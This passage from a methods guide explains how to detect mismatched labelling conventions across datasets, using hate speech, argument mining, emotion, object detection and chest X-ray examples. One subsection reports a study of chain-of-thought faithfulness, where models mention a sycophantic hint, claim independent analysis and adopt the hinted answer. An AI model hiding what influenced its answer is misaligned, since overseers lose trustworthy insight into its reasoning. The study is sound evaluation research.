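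The models mostly carried over vocabulary from one dataset to another. A rule that calls every sentence with "should" a claim scores 0.76 on the microtexts, better than the logistic regression trained on them. Although the mixed-genre and LiveJournal data are noisy, models trained on them picked up this cue and did well on other datasets. Models trained on the tidier student essays did not. A good score on another dataset is therefore weak evidence that two conventions agree, because one shared word can produce much of that score.

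The results also include a clear model failure. A neural network trained on the blogs and user comments scored the same on three other datasets as a baseline that never predicts a claim. The logistic regression, trained on the same labels, scored 7 to 15 points higher on those datasets. The mismatch in labels was the same for both models, so it can't explain the gap between them. The more likely cause is that their training dataset has only 211 claims, too few for the network.

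### Who the annotators were

Two teams can follow the same guideline and still produce different labels if one employs experts and the other crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. In the hate speech table, experts labelled Waseem and Hovy's tweets, while crowdworkers labelled Davidson, Founta and HatEval. A fair comparison needs both groups to label the same items, so agreement figures from different datasets are weak evidence of the effect. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists one German collection where agreement among crowdworkers was 0.19 and another where two experts reached 0.68 to 0.78, but the texts and the agreement measures also differ.

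Barbarestani and colleagues made this comparison with their 39 discussions. Five crowdworkers labelled each one under the same guideline as the three experts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.36 between pairs of crowdworkers. Yet kappa between the crowd's majority label and the experts' final label was also 0.58, because voting cancelled much of the inconsistency among individual crowdworkers. The crowd was not clearly stricter than the experts either. Crowdworkers flagged 141 comments on average, while the individual experts flagged 120, 139 and 142.

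The groups differed more on finer labels. Crowdworkers recorded political affiliation as the target in 22 comments on average, compared with 14 for the experts, and disability in 12, compared with 21 for the experts. One possible reason is that insults such as "moron" count as disability under the guideline, while an untrained reader might take them for ordinary rudeness. If so, a classifier trained on one group's category labels would score lower when tested on the other's, even though the two groups flag about the same number of comments.

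Two other projects compared their non-expert annotators with experts before relying on them. In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018), two experts and ten crowdworkers labelled 200 sentences on each of eight topics. The experts reached a kappa of 0.72 with each other. The researchers then measured how well the crowd agreed with the experts as they reduced it from ten workers to two, and chose seven workers per sentence for the rest of the data. For *Changes in European Solidarity Before and During COVID-19* (2021), students labelled tweets after three rounds of training, and most reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7 with the experts. The students' share of the final dataset contains more tweets expressing solidarity than the experts' share, but the two groups mostly labelled different tweets, so the difference may come from the tweets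 rather than the students.

Annotators differ in more than expertise. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite findings that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Differences like these shift labels in a predictable direction, so they can go into the table of predictions. But 78 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed have no information about who the annotators were.

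### What the dataset was for

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, which a researcher needs to study beliefs about hate speech, people label according to their own views and their disagreements are treated as information. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written rule, whether or not they agree with it, so disagreement is treated as a sign that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. An engineer who enforces a platform's policy needs this second kind.

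To show the difference, they had three groups of 20 crowdworkers label the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset. They picked tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one. The table gives the results, with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
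| Does it meet the criteria? (detailed guideline) | 94% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria? (short definition) | 73% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no better than those who gave personal opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. Many papers print only a short definition. If their annotators saw nothing more, this result suggests that the labels on borderline posts mostly reflect personal opinion, and that comparing two such definitions word by word will predict little about how those posts are labelled. The experiment used tweets chosen to be difficult, so the effect is probably smaller on a whole dataset.

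Few datasets are clearly descriptive or clearly prescriptive. Röttger and colleagues classify Waseem and Hovy's dataset and Davidson's as neither. The Dynamic dataset is clearly prescriptive, because its annotators followed a detailed guideline and an expert resolved disagreements.

The purpose also affects where the line falls. A moderation team deciding whether to remove a post needs a rule that different moderators will apply in the same way. Even if half of all readers find a post hateful, the rule still has to classify it as hateful or not. A social scientist may not need a line. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), the 11,143 annotators of MHS answered ten survey questions about each comment, on matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation and violence, so that researchers could place the comments on a scale of hatefulness. To turn such a scale into a yes-or-no label, someone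 has to choose a cut-off, and that choice changes the labelling convention.

Moderators may also follow rules that appear in no guideline. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes 1.45 million reader comments from the website Gazzetta, whose moderators were sometimes told to be stricter, for instance during violent events. They rejected about 30% of comments overall, but 22% in a sample with no such periods. A classifier trained on all the comments would mix the two levels of strictness, and could lose points on the calmer sample even though the website and the moderators were the same. (Guard models, the classifiers that flag harmful requests to AI systems, also depend on a company's policy, which the sixth step takes up.)

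### What cross-dataset tests of hate speech have found

The early studies that Yin and Zubiaga reviewed offer some evidence that differing definitions contribute to poor transfer between datasets. A 2020 study among them represented each label by the average of the word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) in its posts. Davidson's "hate speech" label was close to HatEval's and far from all of Waseem and Hovy's labels. Models also transferred badly between Davidson's dataset and Waseem and Hovy's, which is consistent with their different rules about slurs. But these averages also depend on the posts' topics, and the teams had collected their tweets with different search terms.

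Other results in the review suggest that factors besides the guidelines affect transfer. Models trained on one of three abusive-language datasets scored above 70 F1 on the other two, while pairings with other datasets reached around 60 or less. The researchers credited the share of explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Another team found good transfer between Founta and a dataset of offensive tweets and attributed it to similar search terms.

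Newer work has the same difficulty. In *To Jev or Not?*, the small language model DistilBERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 on the test suite HateCheck after training on Dynamic, but only 0.33 after training on HateXplain. Dynamic and HateCheck have similar rules, since both concern attacks on particular groups and exempt texts that reject hate. Both also consist of texts that people wrote to probe classifiers. Either similarity could explain the higher score, and the researchers decline to attribute cross-dataset losses to definitions alone.

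There is also evidence that the conventions have a lot in common. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) names conflicting guidelines as a cause of label disagreement between hate speech datasets, yet its model trained on all the datasets together beat the models trained on each one separately. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic posts and found them fairly stable across datasets with different labelling schemes, which it takes as evidence that its labels fit several human standards. But one of its models had an F1 of 90% on one dataset and 71% on HateXplain, so a mismatch in conventions is still possible. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) collects definitions of hate speech, and its Indonesian and Spanish entries are nearly interchangeable, since both describe speech that disparages people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation.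 Most posts that attack an ethnic group outright are probably hateful under any of these rules, so the predictions should focus on borderline posts.

### When the written rules and the labels diverge

A guideline records what annotators were supposed to do, but the ceiling depends on what they did. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) show in *Harmful Language Datasets* how much the two can differ. They had crowdworkers relabel posts from existing datasets under five definitions. A classifier trained on Davidson's original hate speech labels had an accuracy of 0.82 on held-back posts from the same dataset. When new annotators relabelled such posts using Davidson's own definition of hate speech, its accuracy was 0.64, lower than the 0.75 it had when they used a different definition, of "toxic" comments. The new annotators had a short definition and some examples, much like the group in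 Röttger and colleagues' experiment that relied on personal opinion.

Khurana and colleagues found a similar gap between a dataset's definition and what models learn from it. They trained models on each of their six datasets and tested them on an extended version of HateCheck, expecting at least 80% accuracy on whatever the dataset's definition included. Davidson's definition covers incitement to violence, incitement to hatred, and insults to a group, but models trained on that dataset did well only on incitement to violence. The MHS definition includes attacks on dominant groups, but models trained on MHS often missed them. A definition is therefore an unreliable guide to what a model has learned, and the gap can come from the labels, too few training examples, or the model.

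Sometimes there are no published rules to compare. Wang and colleagues found that 23 of the 135 datasets give no definition, and 71 borrow one from earlier work. The annotation instructions for HateXplain are unpublished, so *To Jev or Not?* substituted Davidson's definition, which doesn't specify any groups. Khurana and colleagues instead relied on the groups listed in the HateXplain paper and inferred that dominant groups count as targets. The two readings lead to different predictions about a post that insults white people.

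When the guideline is missing or vague, the evaluator can follow Daxenberger and colleagues and read about 50 positive items from each dataset, plus some similar-looking negatives, to infer the rule. It helps if two people do this separately. Where they infer different rules, the evaluator should enter "unknown" in the table and not count errors on those items as evidence for or against a mismatch until someone has relabelled the items.

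## Second step: measure agreement within each dataset and between them

Comparing guidelines gives a list of items that the two conventions should label differently. To check whether annotators do label them differently, we can have source and target annotators label the same items, then calculate agreement among the source annotators, among the target annotators, and between the two groups.

High agreement within both groups and low agreement across them point to a convention mismatch, because each group is applying a consistent rule and the rules conflict. If agreement is low within the groups, it will usually be low across them too, even when everyone follows the same rule. The disagreement may then come from careless annotators, ambiguous items or a vague guideline.

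The agreement figures that dataset papers print can't replace this test, since each team measured agreement on its own items. Each group has to label the same items, with at least two annotators per item. If the original source annotators are no longer available, new ones can apply the source guideline, although Korre and colleagues' experiment showed that newcomers may read a definition differently from the people who first used it. (Another substitute is the agreement between models trained on the two datasets, which the third step applies to chest X-rays.)

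All three figures should measure agreement between individual annotators. Majority labels contain less noise, as Barbarestani and colleagues found with crowdworkers, so a figure based on them is not comparable with one based on individual labels.

### Cross-replication reliability

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, turn this comparison into a formula. Their cross-kappa uses pairs of labels, always one from each group:

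κ_x = 1 − d_o / d_e

Here d_o is how often the two labels differ when both belong to the same item, and d_e is how often they differ when the items are paired at random, which is the disagreement expected by chance. If each group has only one annotator, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa.

Noise within either group lowers cross-kappa, so Wong and colleagues divide it by the geometric mean of the two within-group kappas:

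normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_source × κ_target)

A value of 1 means that annotators agree with the other group about as much as with their own. The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements.

The 1,000 posts from the earlier worked example show why the correction matters. Of these, 200 are hateful under the source rule, 300 under the target rule, and 180 under both. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong label by their own rule on some share of the posts, at random and independently of everyone else.

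| | Kappa within source group | Kappa within target group | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules, no slips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Different rules, slips on 10% of posts | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Both groups use the source rule, slips on 16% of posts | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A cross-kappa of 0.36 can therefore come from a real difference in rules or from carelessness alone. The normalised cross-kappa distinguishes the two cases, and it barely changes when annotators with different rules become less careful.

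Wong and colleagues tried the method on four million judgements of the emotions faces express in video clips. Crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same clips on the same platform with the same form, so any difference between the cities comes from the annotators.

| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
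| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other about contentment more than annotators in Mexico City or Budapest did, but their agreement with annotators in either of those cities was about what chance would produce. They seem to have had a consistent idea of contentment that annotators in the other two cities didn't share, which is the pattern expected from a convention mismatch. For awe, cross-kappa and the agreement within each city are both nearly as low, so most of the disagreement is probably noise.

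The normalised figure is unreliable when agreement within the groups is very low, because it is then calculated by dividing by a very small number. For contemplation, the kappas within Mexico City and Budapest were 0.05 and 0.12, and cross-kappa was 0.07. This gives a normalised value of 0.90, but a cross-kappa of 0.04 would have given about 0.51. Wong and colleagues have no formula for the margin of error and suggest estimating it by resampling the data. They tested the method only on a change of annotators, but expect it to work equally well for a change of guidelines. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends the same measure for annotation tasks repeated at different times and in different settings.

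### Testing whether the gap is due to chance

With few annotators, agreement within a group can exceed agreement across groups by chance. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the annotators' group memberships and recalculates the agreement figures. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a gap as large as the observed one, the difference between the groups is probably real.

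They applied the test to a dataset in which 104 people in the United States judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. On a chance-corrected scale like kappa's, agreement was 0.22 among white men and 0.17 between white men and everyone else. The ratio of the first number to the second was significantly higher than in random groups. One reason was that white men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe".

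Asian women showed the opposite pattern, agreeing less with each other (0.07) than with others (0.13). Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups that agree more with outsiders. An evaluator who finds this pattern among the source annotators should not treat them as sharing one convention.

The same test works for source and target annotators who have all labelled the same items, provided there are enough annotators. Six annotators can form two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even a perfect separation would have a 1 in 10 chance of arising at random. With five annotators in each group, there are 126 ways, and the chance falls to 1 in 126.

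### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Low agreement within a group may mean that its members hold different but stable views, or that individual annotators are inconsistent. To find out, we can ask the same annotators to label some items again after a break.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. They used 50 items from each of four tasks, including offensive language detection and sentiment analysis, and the original annotators had disagreed on these items. On average, the crowdworkers repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. They therefore disagreed with themselves about 26% of the time and with each other about 33%, so stable differences of opinion seem to explain only a minor part of the disagreement on these difficult items.

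Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but stick to their own labels, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with each other and also change their own labels. Two researchers then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and their final classifications had no significant relation to the agreement figures. Self-agreement is thus a reasonable measure of how noisy a group's labels are, but there is little evidence that it explains why a particular item is hard.

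If source annotators contradict their own earlier labels on an item, it has no settled source label and should count as neither agreed nor disputed in a test for mismatch. Evaluators will usually have to collect the repeat labels themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that report self-agreement.

Language models used as annotators need the same check. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) used three models to label the structure of arguments, and each model gave the same label in all three runs for 81% to 89% of items. As with kappa in the first section, correcting for chance lowered the score where one label dominated, even though raw agreement was highest there. It is therefore better to report both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

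### Can a model agree with annotators better than they agree with each other?

Many researchers have assumed that inter-annotator agreement is the upper limit of machine performance. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) adopts this as its main hypothesis. If it were true, a model that reached the agreement figure would have no room to improve, and this limit would apply in addition to the one set by a convention mismatch.

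Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that state the assumption that a system can't score above the agreement between annotators. Neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that establishes it. The service also looked for counterexamples, starting from about 100 papers, and found six papers with a total of 20 systems that scored above annotator agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in trial recordings. For those systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

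Because the service was looking for counterexamples, we can't use these numbers to estimate how often models exceed the agreement figure. Some of the comparisons may also be between F1 and kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this comparison for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero and the two scores coincide. In a task with two labels, such as lie or truth, chance agreement is substantial and kappa is usually much lower than F1.

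*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoids that problem by using the same score for people and model in a simulation. Each item is a number x drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Two simulated annotators each label an item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so they share a standard but apply it noisily. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A logistic regression is trained on the combined training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators' labels, while the annotators had 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

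A model that always picks the likelier label agrees with annotators at least as often as they agree with each other. Suppose that each annotator has an 80% chance of calling a certain post hateful. Two annotators agree on it with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always calls it hateful agrees with either annotator 80% of the time. In general, if the chance of a positive label is p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than the model's rate of agreement with each annotator, the larger of p and 1 − p. A model can learn which label is likelier because random slips tend to cancel out over many training examples.

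#### When the result reverses

Richie and colleagues then varied four conditions: how noisy the annotators were, how much their thresholds for a positive label differed, whether they used information that the model lacked, and whether the model's outputs were partly random. The model had the higher average F1 in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the annotators used a second variable that the model lacked, and in seven of those the model's outputs were also random. In the eighth, that variable was relatively important, and the annotators were consistent and shared a threshold.

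The model's advantage grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart. The model had learned from both annotators and settled on a threshold between theirs, so it was closer to each of them than they were to each other. In a cross-dataset test, the model has usually learned only from the source annotators, so nothing in its training moves its threshold towards the one used in the target dataset.

### Why averaging doesn't remove a mismatch

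In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, where each annotator mislabels 10% of them, two target annotators agree on 82% of posts. The next table gives the target accuracy of two classifiers, each of which applies one of the rules without error.

| Source of the target label | Perfect source classifier | Perfect target classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Majority of three annotators | 0.84 | 0.97 |
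| Majority of a very large number | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Noise in the test labels limits a model's score, but the limit is higher than the raw agreement between two annotators, A. If there are two possible labels and annotators make errors independently and at the same rate on every post, the best possible accuracy against one annotator's labels is (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. With A = 0.82, this gives 0.90. Using majority-vote labels reduces the noise and raises the limit towards 1.

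The perfect source classifier also scores higher with cleaner target labels, but it can't get past 0.86. On the 140 disputed posts, additional votes make the target label differ more reliably from the source label. A low score that remains after several target annotators have voted is therefore harder to attribute to careless labelling. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of measuring height with bathroom scales. More readings make the result more reliable, but they still measure weight.

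In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta show that machine learning can tolerate labels with low agreement as long as the disagreements look like random noise, which cancels out. When the disagreements follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern, and its score looks better than it should. For instance, source annotators might tend to label any post with a certain swear word hateful, contrary to their guideline. This habit is part of the source convention even though nobody wrote it down. A model that learned it would score higher on held-back source data and lower on a target dataset whose annotators don't share it.

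### An estimated bound for object detection

*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimates the highest score any object detector could reach when the test labels contradict each other. A detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object's category. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale of 0 to 100. It combines precision and recall over all categories, and counts a detector's box as correct only if it overlaps a labelled box sufficiently.

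In LVIS, a large photo dataset, two people had independently annotated the same 5,000 images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one set of annotations as the correct labels and the other as a detector's output, swapping the roles at random. They calculated mAP on 1,000 random samples, each with a tenth of the images, and used the spread of the results to estimate an upper bound on mAP of between 62.63 and 67.52. The best detector at the time scored 66.8, which is within that range, so they conclude that the labels now limit performance on LVIS more than the models do.

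This bound is a form of inter-annotator agreement, so a detector that averages out individual annotators' random mistakes could exceed it. The average over the samples was 65.1, so the best detector already matched the labels slightly better than the annotators matched each other. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst note that if most annotators in a dataset share a convention, a model that follows it could also score higher than the agreement between annotators suggests. For LVIS, the interval is better read as a sign that further gains will be hard to interpret than as a limit no model can pass.

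Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst left two other datasets out of their estimates because the figures for them reflect differences between two sets of guidelines rather than variation under one set. Another team had relabelled images from COCO and Open Images under its own guidelines. Agreement between the old and new labels averaged only 28.4 mAP for COCO and 20.6 mAP for Open Images.

To diagnose a mismatch, we want a comparison across guidelines, and figures this low would fit a large difference in rules. But the relabelled data covered only five categories, some annotations could not be matched to their images, and the team's way of choosing images could miss overlooked objects. We also don't know how well annotators agreed under either guideline alone. A low figure can also occur under a single guideline. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst estimate a bound of about 47 for a set of chest X-rays that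 three radiologists labelled by the same rules.

### What one-directional disagreement reveals

We have to count the disagreements in each direction to learn which group applies the label more broadly, because agreement scores don't measure this. A March 2026 experiment on the reasoning language models write before answering shows how informative these counts can be.

The question was whether a model admits it when a hint has influenced its answer. A hint might be a remark that a professor favours answer B. Researchers call the written reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledges the hint. Three classifiers judged the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning from 12 models:

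| Classifier | Share judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, with language models judging further cases | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, as judge | 69.7% |

Kappa between the combined system and the Claude judge ranged from 0.06 for sycophancy hints (such as the professor's opinion) to 0.42 for hints about how a grading system works. For the professor hints, the combined system labeled 883 cases faithful that the Claude judge labeled unfaithful, and the reverse happened in two cases.

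In many of these cases, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, describes an independent analysis, and then reaches the same answer as the professor. The combined system counts the mention as an acknowledgement. The Claude judge does not, because it requires an admission that the hint was a reason for the answer. Any response that admits relying on a hint also mentions it, so almost all disagreements should be cases that the combined system counts and the Claude judge doesn't, as they were here.

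A lopsided split of disagreements does not prove nesting, though. Suppose a loose classifier labels 970 of 1,000 cases positive and a strict one labels 540 positive. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, about 446 cases would be positive only for the loose classifier and 16 only for the strict one. If the strict definition were nested in the loose one, those counts would be 430 and 0. The evidence for nesting is therefore a smaller count near zero, together with what a reader finds in the disputed cases. Kappa would be only 0.07 in the nested example, even though a single difference in strictness explains every disagreement.

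The pattern did not hold when the hint was hidden in data attached to the question. In that case, the Claude judge counted more responses than the keyword search did, by 9.5 percentage points. One model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format", which the judge classified as an indirect reference to the hint. The keyword search missed it because it matched only particular terms. If the phrase does refer to the hint, the search failed by its own standard, since it was meant to find mentions. Even classifiers with nested definitions can therefore disagree partly because one of them makes mistakes.

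Changing the classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the combined system, with 98.9% of its reasoning judged faithful, but seventh under the Claude judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Models differ in how often they mention a hint without admitting that they relied on it, so a change of definition doesn't lower every score by the same amount. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which ranking is right. Faithfulness scores from different classifiers should not be compared until the classifiers have judged the same reasoning.

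## Third step: train and test across several datasets

To see how the labels affect a model, we can train one model on each of several datasets and test every model on all of them. This requires no new labels. The results form a cross-corpus matrix, a table with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. A single low score could have any of the causes listed in the first section, but the pattern across the table can rule some of them out.

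### Building the matrix

The models should differ only in their training data.

- Use the same architecture, training settings and number of items for every dataset. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each of 17 datasets, although the largest has 50 times as many sentences as the smallest.
- Keep related items together. All X-rays of one patient, or all posts by one user, belong in the same portion of the data.
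- Train each model several times with different random seeds, which set its starting weights. A gap between two datasets means little if two seeds differ by as much.
- Include a reference model trained on the target's own training portion. Its score, on the diagonal of the matrix, shows how well this architecture can learn the target labels at all.
- Refit the thresholds on some target items, and report the scores before and after.
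- Leave out one dataset at a time, train on all the others together, and test on the one left out.

Thresholds can have a large effect on cross-dataset results. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven image-recognition networks on each of four public collections of chest X-rays and kept the thresholds from the training collection for every test. One network had an F1 of 0.76 on its own collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 0.29 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. On MIMIC-CXR its recall was 0.999, but its specificity, the share of negatives correctly identified, was 0.001, because it flagged nearly every image for every condition. Its AUC was still 0.66, so the scores contained some information that the old thresholds discarded. Rafferty and Rajan kept the thresholds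 fixed because hospitals can rarely reset them. That is a sensible way to predict performance in use, but it doesn't show how much of the loss new thresholds would recover.

### Reading rows and columns

The first columns to check are those where every outside model does badly. If the reference model does well there, the target labels follow some consistent pattern that the other datasets don't contain. AEC, a set of sentences from an online debate forum, is a clear case in Feger and colleagues' matrix. Its labels depend on five markers ("so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that"). The best reference model had a macro-F1 of 0.96, while models trained on the other 16 datasets combined scored between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. When Feger and colleagues deleted function words such as "so" and "if" from the sentences, the reference score fell to 0.59 or less. The labelling rule is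 therefore a good explanation for both the high reference score and the low outside scores.

A low reference score may mean that the labels are noisy, the task is hard or there is too little training data. On Wikipedia talk pages, for example, the best reference model reached only 0.65, so outside models that score 0.54 to 0.59 are only 0.06 to 0.11 behind it.

If a dataset has both a low column and a low row (the model trained on it does badly on all the others), an unusual annotation convention becomes more likely. Unusual inputs can produce the same pattern, so checking the annotation guidelines is still necessary.

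Some pairs of datasets are asymmetric, meaning that a model trained on A does well on B but a model trained on B does badly on A. If both datasets contained the same items, a difference in annotation rules could not cause this asymmetry in accuracy, F1 or kappa, because those scores are the same whichever set of labels is treated as correct. The cause may be that disputed items are more common in A, or that A has more or cleaner training data.

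AUC can depend on which dataset is used for training and which for testing, even when both contain the same posts. Suppose 5% of posts are hateful under a narrow rule and 10% under a broader rule that includes all of them. For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, AUC is the average of recall and specificity. A perfect narrow classifier tested on the broad labels finds half of the positives and has no false positives, so its AUC is 0.75. A perfect broad classifier tested on the narrow labels finds all the positives and wrongly flags 5 of every 95 negatives, so its AUC is 0.97. Training on the broader dataset would seem to produce a much better model, although both classifiers apply their own rules perfectly.

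When datasets share several labels, we can also compare how much performance drops for each label. If a model recognises enlarged hearts at a second hospital but not pneumonia, a general difference in image quality is not enough to explain the failure. Either the two hospitals label pneumonia differently, or their images differ in a way that affects recognising pneumonia in particular.

### Chest X-rays from four collections

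Cohen and colleagues built such a matrix from over 200,000 chest X-rays, taking one frontal view per patient. The four main collections were NIH, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert (from Stanford) and PadChest (from Alicante in Spain). Programs had extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, though physicians had labelled 27% of PadChest by hand. Cohen and colleagues read the label descriptions and identified 18 labels that the datasets had in common. They trained three copies of the same network on each collection and averaged the copies' outputs.

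They also refitted the threshold for each test set and label, choosing the value t with the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. They then rescaled the scores so that t became 0.5. A score x up to t becomes x / (2t), and a higher score becomes 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − t)). With t = 0.8, a score of 0.79 becomes 0.49 and counts as negative. Choosing t on the test images themselves makes the models look slightly better than they are, but it rules out misplaced thresholds as an explanation for disagreement between models.

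| How well models transferred | Findings |
|---|---|
| Best | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs), effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
| Reasonably | Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), emphysema, hernia, lung opacity |
| Poorly or unevenly | Infiltration, pneumonia, fracture, pneumothorax (air around a lung) |

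For pneumonia, NIH has both a low row and a low column. The NIH model did badly on other collections, and models that did well elsewhere did badly on NIH. A shortage of examples seems unlikely to explain the low row. Only 168 of the NIH images used have the pneumonia label, but even fewer, 82, have the edema label, and edema transferred well. A shortage of NIH training examples also wouldn't explain the low column, because those models were trained on other collections.

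Infiltration transferred worst, although NIH and PadChest each have thousands of examples. Rafferty and Rajan left this label out of their own comparison because it was too ambiguous or broad. The most likely cause is therefore a difference in annotation convention.

A network trained on all the collections together beat almost every other model, with pneumonia on NIH as an exception. Cohen and colleagues then left each target collection out of training in turn. They concluded that the network's advantage came from having trained on images from the target collection, not from having learned the findings better.

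#### How far the models agreed

Cohen and colleagues also calculated kappa between models trained on different collections, as a substitute for agreement between annotators. Models trained on the same collection with different seeds had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, which is about the most one can expect across collections. Agreement across collections was poor for uncommon findings. It was generally good for cardiomegaly, except with the NIH model, even though that model's AUC was mostly good.

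Cohen and colleagues found it concerning that models could disagree and still perform well. For rare findings, arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose 5% of images show a finding, and two models each detect 80% of those cases and wrongly flag 10% of the other images. If their mistakes are independent, their kappa is only 0.20, even though both learned the same definition. A low kappa between models is therefore weaker evidence of a mismatch than a low kappa between careful annotators. In other cases, models agreed on a finding but still had a low AUC, which is a reason to check the test labels more closely.

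#### The relabelled NIH images

Two other projects had relabelled samples of the NIH images by hand, so Cohen and colleagues could compare the old and new labels without any model. Agreement on positive cases was generally poor, with an F1 of only 0.10 for pneumonia.

The F1 of 0.10 is low partly because of how Cohen and colleagues matched the labels, and it doesn't show that nine out of ten NIH pneumonia labels are wrong. The new pneumonia labels come from a competition on the website Kaggle, for which one radiologist per image marked lung opacity, any area that looks abnormally dense. Cohen and colleagues counted this mark as both "lung opacity" and "pneumonia", but pneumonia is only one cause of opacity. If every NIH pneumonia case also showed an opacity, then by the formula for nested conventions, an F1 of 0.10 would mean that NIH's pneumonia label covers about 5% of the images with an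 opacity.

Opacity offers a fairer comparison because both relabelling projects marked it. The F1 between their labels was 0.73. In the second project, run by Google, three readers labelled each image and disagreed about opacity in 10% of cases.

### Did the labels change, or the images?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the labels are the main problem. They argue that if only the images had changed, one would not expect over half of the findings to transfer well while the rest vary widely.

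The main rival explanation is that the networks learned shortcuts specific to one hospital's images. Cohen and colleagues mention this possibility and cite *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia models on 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems.

A shortcut can affect one finding and not the others, which weakens Cohen and colleagues' argument. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so a network can do well by detecting the tube. That cue would be useless on X-rays taken before treatment, but detection of enlarged hearts would be unaffected. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) investigates this shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and report text, using hand annotations of drains for 3,709 NIH images labelled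 pneumothorax. With annotations like these, researchers can measure recall separately for pneumothorax cases with and without a visible drain. If recall is much lower without a drain, the model is relying on the tube.

Some of Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that models do worse on other collections because the labels differ. Pneumothorax models generally did better on their own collection than on others, but they did well on the NIH images that Google's readers had relabelled. If the problem were how another hospital's images look, new labels should not have helped. However, the relabelled sample has only 72 cases of pneumothorax and 60 of fracture, and every model did very badly on fractures there.

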